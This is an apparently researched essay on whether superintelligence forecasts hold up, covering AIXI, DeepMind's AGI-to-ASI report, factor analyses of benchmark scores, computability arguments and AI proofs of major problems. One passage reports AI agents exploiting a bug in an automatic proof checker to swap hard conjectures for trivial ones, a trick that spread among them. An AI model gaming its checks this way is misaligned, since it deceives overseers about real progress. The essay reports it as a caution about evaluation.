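It is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice, given what the players know.

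AIXI has three serious defects as a model of real intelligence. The most obvious is that nobody can build it. No procedure can compute K in general, because no procedure can determine which programs run forever. Even if K were known, working out all the possible futures would take an infeasible amount of computation. The measure is therefore only "asymptotically computable" (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). A computer can approach the true score with ever more computation, but turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. They prefer a clean definition with imperfect tests to defining intelligence as whatever the available tests measure.

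AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world or reason properly about another agent like itself. It considers only computable environments, but it is not computable, so no environment it considers can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose that two identical copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate, and that each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Under classical game theory, both should betray. An agent of the new kind treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so both cooperate and do better than if both had betrayed.

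The scores depend on the choice of reference machine, which is the most damaging defect for anyone who wants an objective scale. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and Legg and Hutter have to pick one. If the toy case used a machine with chess built in, chess might need a program of only two bits, and the button games six and eight bits. The chess program would then score 0.260 and the learner 0.017, which reverses their order. For Kolmogorov complexity, the choice matters little in the long run, because any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents.

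Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. They built a machine that gives AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior. With this prior, AIXI starts out nearly certain that the world will behave normally as long as it follows a particular policy, and that any departure will bring zero reward forever. If it is 99% sure of this, it values any departure at no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If it never departs from the policy, it never gets evidence against this belief. In one case, AIXI could spend its life predicting only a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right.

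AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its reference machine differs from the one that defines the measure. With some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This is a considerable concession, because Hutter helped create the measure.

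The formal work answers Adams, since it has produced a precise definition of intelligence and theorems about it. It only partly answers Kelly, because Leike and Hutter proved about artificial agents roughly what he had argued about animals, that the ranking depends on the weights. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem when one system beats another at nearly everything, since most reasonable weights would then give the same ranking. But Yudkowsky and Soares already make that argument without the mathematics.

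### Google DeepMind on what lies beyond the human level

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and thirteen co-authors including Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter measure as an informal guide to what "more intelligent" means. It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could always win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

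Their main reason to expect AI to pass the human level does not depend on a theory of intelligence. An AI is a program, and programs have advantages that brains lack:

- **Speed.** Language models can already take in several books in seconds, and faster hardware also speeds up their reasoning.
- **Memory.** An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and present systems have already memorized large parts of the internet.
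- **Copying.** An operator can duplicate a trained AI along with everything it has learned, or pause it, back it up and move it to a better computer. Training another human expert takes decades.
- **Shared experience.** Identical systems can pool what they learn directly, whereas people have to put it into words and hope that others understand.

All of these advantages grow with computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if AI reached parity with human researchers, the AI research workforce could keep growing about 25-fold a year, with running efficiency rising tenfold and the amount of hardware two and a half times. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. This is a serious problem for skeptics who rely on AI stalling near the human level, because many fast, cheap, human-level researchers could be formidable together. It is less clear how much they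 would gain from working together. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a crowd of near-identical language models can achieve more together than its members could separately, as a varied group of people can.

They also mention some disadvantages of digital machines. Analog computation, as in brains, might use less energy. And because people can communicate only slowly, they have to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine with fast connections might never need to learn such models.

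Genewein and colleagues say plainly that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They list six kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it restricts |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the speed and energy cost of computation, and how much information fits in a given space |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather, which take as long as they take unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them |
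| Physical manipulation | What anyone can make from matter with finite space and energy, and how fast |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose exact solution needs too much computation, though approximate solutions are often good enough |
| Logic | Questions that no procedure can settle, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

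Several of these restate Kelly's objections to "thinkism" more precisely. But Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to work out from the list which concrete feats are possible. The list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure aging, simulate a full human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of preindustrial times.

Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess. Perfect play would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, so a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. This hardly matters in practice, because ordinary computers already play superb chess by using shortcuts. To show that a feat is out of reach, a theorist would have to prove that even good approximate solutions require too much computation, and few such proofs exist. For many problems, the only way to learn how well shortcuts work may be to find them and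 run them. The researchers therefore think that forecasters will have to rely mainly on measurement, for instance by extrapolating how performance improves as developers train larger models.

AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Existing tests are quickly ceasing to be useful, and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence above the human level, where people can no longer supply the right answers. In one study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. A forecaster who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the use of this trick for rapid progress in mathematics.

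This "evaluation problem" is one of seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence. Developers could run out of good training data, or of money, energy and chips. Present methods might not be enough. AI trained on human ideas might be unable to form new ones, which the report calls the "abstraction barrier". Governments or the public might force a slowdown. Research could also become harder as a field matures. Improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company with capable AI researchers could put eighteen times as many of them on a problem within weeks, or even hours, by moving computing power from other work. But the AI researchers would still have to wait for experimental results. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each bottleneck would stop progress or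 only slow it.

They find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at the human level, because several of the bottlenecks would have to become hard barriers at once. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before it reaches AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. They say superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

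This is a good reason for concern, but it falls well short of MIRI's confidence that humanity will probably die. The report is about capability. Genewein and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that researchers will solve AI safety well enough, though they warn that this is a big assumption. Their research agenda lists as an open question whether anyone can predict what a superintelligence will be able to do. Cegłowski would agree that the question is open, but he takes that as a reason not to believe the forecasts, while Genewein and colleagues take it as a reason to prepare for a wide range of outcomes.

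## Is intelligence one general ability?

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, defends Kelly's claim that human minds are specialized. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun objects that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialized (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, 2025). He says people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are missing. In an earlier talk, which Columbia Engineering covered, he said that people can think only of the problems they are able to imagine. His main example is chess. Computers play it far better than people do because playing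 well means following a great many branching lines of moves, and human brains are too slow and have too little memory for that. Yet robots, he said, still cannot do what any cat can.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, which the Legg–Hutter measure scores, means doing well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks both brains and today's large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

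Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can learn in a lifetime. A grid of twenty squares, each black or white, can show about a million patterns, and the number of ways to sort those patterns into two groups has more than 315,000 digits. Almost none of these sortings follows a rule much shorter than a full list of which group each pattern belongs to. Someone with endless time and paper could learn any sorting from its list, which makes people general in Hassabis's sense. Nobody could do so in practice, which is LeCun's point. But people have no use for a random list of a million answers, so this kind of narrowness matters very little to them.

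Neither view implies that machines will stay below the human level. LeCun thinks they can reach it. His reason for not fearing them is that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. That claim is about the goals of AI systems, and it does not depend on whether intelligence is a single ability.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle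 only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They think a useful definition of AGI has to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that each of the popular definitions fails at least one of these requirements. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, is not consistent, because it treats human abilities as general and leaves out physical tasks. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is not assessable, because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

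Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This emphasis on learning addresses a real weakness of current AI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in May 2026 that today's models still cannot learn from experience, although he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, The Decoder reported.

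SAI shares some problems with the definitions it would replace. How fast a system learns depends on which tasks the tester chooses, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. One system might learn chess in a minute and contract law in a year, while another does the reverse. Ranking them requires weighting the tasks, and the Legg–Hutter measure also needs weights to rank agents.

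The definition also doesn't make SAI any less dangerous than AGI. An AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people do can learn to exceed them at hacking, persuasion, military planning and AI research. That satisfies the premise that people will build superhuman AI, with a delay while the system learns. The delay could make the danger harder to see, because a test of the system's abilities today would reveal little about what it could do next month.

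SAI might instead consist of many separate specialists, which would be more reassuring. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, and they point to the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that a system that learns several tasks can become worse at each, because the tasks compete for its capacity. A protein-folding program that knows nothing about people is unlikely to take over the world. But Goldfeder and colleagues also want engineers to combine specialists into larger systems where necessary, and a system that combined specialists in strategy, hacking and negotiation under common direction would raise the same worries as a single AI with all those skills.

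So far, general systems have also done better against specialists than one would expect from this argument. In November 2026 Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), it beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. The general model may have had more data and computing power than the specialists, so this result doesn't refute Goldfeder and colleagues, who compare systems with the same resources. But it does weaken the practical forecast that specialists will win, because companies seem willing to spend those resources on general models.

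### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which they credit to Wolpert and Macready (1997). It states that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally, so no method is best for every problem.

For example, a forager finds red, brown and white mushrooms. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. The forager learns whether the red and brown kinds are safe and has to guess about the white. One method, the copycat, is to guess that the white kind is like the brown. Another, the contrarian, is to guess the opposite.

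| Red | Brown | White | Copycat's guess | Contrarian's guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
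| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Both methods are right in four of the eight cases, and so is any other method. Whatever the forager has seen of the red and brown mushrooms, exactly two cases remain, one in which the white mushroom is safe and one in which it is poisonous. Any guess is right in one of them.

The result depends on giving all eight possibilities the same weight, which assumes that the red and brown mushrooms carry no information about the white one. In a real forest, mushrooms that grow together may be related and share toxins. If the white kind matches the brown kind 90% of the time, the copycat is right 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%. The real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds, since neither evolution nor science could have worked in one that was.

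This makes the theorem a weak argument against general intelligence. It rules out a system that excels at every conceivable problem, as Hassabis had already conceded, but not one that excels at every problem people care about, because those problems share a great deal of structure. It also counts just as much against SAI, since no system would learn faster than any other on average if all possible tasks counted equally. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by limiting SAI to useful tasks, but most definitions of AGI limit the tasks too. Their remaining objection is that a limited ability should not be called "general", because words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. That is reasonable, but a forecast of AI risk does not need the word.

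Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which spreads finite energy over endless tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that the tasks require few of the same abilities. A person who learns to read can use the same skill for cookery books and legal contracts. How far abilities carry over between tasks is a question for experiment, and the evidence so far comes mostly from test scores.

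### Common factors in human and AI test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that performance on all of them depends on a single general intelligence, which he called *g*. Later research, reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), has found these correlations in many populations and sets of tests. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and it also predicts educational attainment and performance at work.

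The factor is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights that capture as much of the variation as a single number can. If *n* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, its share of the variation is

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

If ten tests are unrelated, the correlation between them (*r*) is 0, and the best single number accounts for only 10% of the variation in scores. If *r* is 0.5, it accounts for 55%, which is about the figure for humans.

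The main factor can account for a large share of the variance in test scores even if there is no single general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Suppose that people have a hundred small abilities, all unrelated and equally important, and that each test uses a random fifty. Any two tests will share about twenty-five, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the main factor would account for about 55% of the variance, even though nobody in this example has any general intelligence. Another theory is that abilities start out separate but help one another grow during childhood. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a cause in the mind, which remains disputed.

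Several researchers have run the same analysis on AI models, with benchmarks (standard tests of AI) in place of mental tests. The earliest large study was Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Later ones include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's paper, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). All four found one dominant factor, though their methods differ and the percentages are only roughly comparable.

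| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the main factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (including variants of the same model) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

AI's larger main factor does not show that AI is more general than people. If everyone in a school from the age of five to eighteen took the same tests, arithmetic, vocabulary and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older pupils are better at all of them. AI test scores can correlate for the same reason, since newer models tend to do better across the tests. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that the main factor closely tracked the models' release dates. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment lowered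 its share from 74.5% to 59.6% on a slightly different measure, although the data were also consistent with no fall at all. A large common factor seems to remain after the adjustment in both studies, and removing the trend also removes some real progress.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that the benchmarks may overlap. The models also learn from much of the same text. Ilić and Gignac left open what their factor measured. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call it achievement because the models seemed to draw more on acquired knowledge than on an ability to reason about new problems.

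Researchers disagree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study of 29 models in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found separate factors, including comprehension and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different ones.

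Zhu therefore tried predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, the plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the differences between models. Three factors accounted for 81%, but this small improvement disappeared when Zhu used a more flexible prediction method, which fitted the data less well. One number captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

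The common factor might also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models specifically to reason at length. The later group contained only four models, so this is only weak evidence.

### What a single capability score leaves out

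The research group Epoch AI relies on these correlations in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, according to the group's newsletter, The Epoch Brief. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169.

No single benchmark could cover that much progress, because strong models eventually get nearly everything right and weak ones get nearly everything wrong. Epoch AI uses models that have taken several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each one:

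expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an *a* of 0.1, a model at 150 would score about 27% and a model at 174 about 80%.

This procedure assumes that one quantity determines performance on every benchmark, apart from noise. The assumption has some support, since benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, have a median correlation of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. But Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations. The scale's units are a convention that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 16% more intelligent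 than GPT-5 or show how far it is from a human.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI looked for what the single scale leaves out. The main factor accounted for about half the variation in the scores, less than in the other studies. A second, much weaker factor separated models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but poor at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This factor was only borderline significant, but it was consistent with Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

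Any composite score also depends on the tests that make it up. In September 2026, as TRT Haber reported in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company then changed the tests twice within a week, and the lead shrank to two points and then to nothing, although neither model had changed. Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra at automating workflows and at software tasks, so the ranking depended on how much of each the index contained.

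Two models with similar overall scores can also differ widely at a particular skill. GPT-6 Astra is only five points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, but it scored 29.8% on the robot test, compared with Fable's 64.9%. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tested whether Fable 5.2 was AGI, defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer through simple errors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems but often struggled to work out what its user wanted.

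*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicted that AI would combine superhuman insight with odd failures, and these observations fit that prediction. They fit Kelly's prediction of hundreds of specialized minds less well, because the systems that have arrived are few and broad, with uneven abilities.

### Whether the risk argument needs a single ability

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the skeptics that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they also grant that more computing power may not always make an AI smarter, and that greater intelligence may not always bring more power. But their argument requires only that AI surpass people at skills of great practical importance. They reply that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees,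 and that a similar gap could open between AI and people even if AI kept some peculiar weaknesses.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows only that such a gap is possible. How likely it is depends partly on why AI models tend to improve at everything together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve across the board because customers want many skills and developers pay for training in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness factor slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence.

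The difference matters a good deal for recursive self-improvement. In a deep world, an AI that became much better at designing AI could produce successors that were also better at persuasion and strategy, without anyone training them for it. In a contingent world, someone would have to gather data and train for each of those skills. A sudden leap in every skill would then be less likely, and developers would have more chances to leave out a dangerous one. They could not always do so, because finding security flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. AI systems that do research could also eventually gather the data and do the training themselves, so a contingent world might delay superintelligence without preventing it.

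More studies of the existing correlations will not decide between the two. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of some unusual skill that models have not trained on and checking whether it still follows general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. Developers could test this more directly by taking identical copies of a model, giving each one extra training in a single subject, such as mathematics or programming, and measuring how much it improved at unrelated things. They would have to repeat this with larger models, since abilities might carry over more as models grow.

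In the version most informative for forecasts of catastrophe, researchers would train a model only in AI research and then test it at strategy, persuasion and hacking. Large gains in those untrained skills would support the fear that progress in one field could quickly lead to superiority in all of them. With little or no gain, a forecaster would need a separate reason to expect each dangerous ability.

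## Is thinking a form of computation?

A forecaster's reason for expecting a dangerous ability has to apply to computers. Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years that brains do something no computer can. Some of them mean that a computer could never perform as well as a person, which would refute the forecasts of catastrophe. Others mean only that a computer would never understand or experience anything, which is compatible with those forecasts.

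### The Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed exact definitions of what a person can work out by following fixed rules. Turing's definition used an idealized clerk with an endless strip of paper, and Church's used a system for rewriting symbols called the lambda calculus. The two definitions look very different, but Turing proved that they cover the same problems. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that both definitions are correct, so that a Turing machine can compute whatever a patient person could work out by following fixed rules.

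No such clerk can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. To see why, suppose a program called Oracle could always tell. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Oracle to check whether that program would finish if given its own text. If the result is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of Oracle's result, so Oracle cannot exist. Few claims about what computers cannot do have been proved like this.

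The Church-Turing thesis is about clerks following rules, and someone could accept it while denying that brains follow rules at all. A claim about brains requires the physical version of the thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch gave this idea a precise form in 1985, using a quantum computer in place of Turing's machine. Quantum computers may solve some problems much faster, but they cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

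| Statement | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Turing's and Church's definitions cover the same problems | Proved |
| No Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether it will finish | Proved |
| A Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by fixed rules (the Church–Turing thesis) | Almost universally accepted, but "working out by fixed rules" is an informal idea, which makes an ordinary proof hard to give |
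| A deterministic device made of discrete parts, with a minimum size for the parts and a maximum speed for signals, can compute only what a Turing machine can | Proved by Robin Gandy in 1980 |
| A Turing machine can simulate any physical process (the physical version) | A conjecture about nature, which a discovery in physics could refute |

The known exceptions to the physical version are contrived. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that an ordinary equation for waves can turn a computable starting state into one that no Turing machine could calculate. But the starting wave must be rough in a way that nobody could set up or measure. Nothing known about the brain's chemistry and electricity looks like this. If the physical version is true, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate a brain molecule by molecule, and the simulation would answer questions as well as the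 original.

Even if thinking is a form of computation, people may not be able to build a computer that thinks. A computable process may still be intractable, or nobody may ever find the right program. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij distinguish computationalism, the view that thinking is computation or that science can understand it as computation, from what they call makeism, the further view that people can therefore remake thinking in a computer.

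### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and later the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), tried to prove that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. They relied on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems, so a Turing machine can print its theorems one after another. For any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved that sentence, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true.

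The argument against machines then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine could prove everything that a human mathematician can prove. Its output would be the theorems of a formal system, F.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is sound, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true, because F is consistent.
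5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Since the same reasoning would work against any machine, Lucas and Penrose concluded that no machine can match a mathematician.

The argument fails at its second and fourth steps, as Hilary Putnam had pointed out in 1960 about an earlier argument of this kind. Gödel proved only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to establish that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and people have no obvious way to do better. F would be an enormous set of rules describing everything the mathematician could ever prove, and nobody could tell by inspecting it that it never leads to a contradiction. People are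 bad at this even with short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took for truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed him in a 1902 letter that they contradicted one another.

People also have something like their own Gödel sentences. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He preferred the first, but his theorem doesn't rule out the second.

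Penrose published a longer version of his argument in 1994 to answer such objections, but it persuaded few logicians. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff also proposed that the brain does something uncomputable in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, through quantum effects that a future theory of gravity would explain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would collapse in less than a trillionth of a second, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation. If Penrose were right, the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis would be false and ordinary computers could not reproduce all of human intelligence, but the argument from Gödel gives no good reason to think he is right.

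### AI proofs of famous problems

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. If mathematical insight were beyond computers, we would expect them to calculate well but make no progress on the great open problems. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is formally about where a certain function equals zero, but it also limits how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. The standard estimate of how many primes there are below a million is too high by about 130, out of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

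The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. AI agents have cheated a proof checker before, so it matters how the proof was checked. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the top of the file matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate checkers then passed the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

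Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then got ahead of him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he conceded in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

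On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between subatomic particles, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. According to the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's models wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language by September 9 and finished translating it into Lean on October 16. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addressed the problem, and accepted it in November. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. The proof does not address the other half of the problem,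 the "mass gap", which Witten guesses is still far from a solution.

One objection is that the machines only combined what people already knew. Witten's remark is consistent with that description of the Yang–Mills proof. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a paper by physicists, also forecasts that machine proofs will at first most likely be novel where progress means combining many techniques and mastering a great deal of detail. The mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but added that nobody had had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. People usually call it creative when a mathematician does that. Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different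 at first glance.

In March, before the proof, the leading mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians will need months to say which of these the proof contains. It is already very hard to argue that computers cannot do creative mathematics, though because of Alpöge's part in the proof, one can still claim that they need a person to point them in a good direction. Understanding AI also warns that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

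The proofs don't strictly refute Lucas and Penrose, whose argument allows a machine to prove any number of theorems within a formal system. But settling the Riemann hypothesis didn't require going outside one. If people have an uncomputable kind of insight, computers didn't need it to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

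Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much broader claim than Lucas in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that mathematics itself makes AGI impossible. Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument in eight steps, of which four are premises:

1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
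2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
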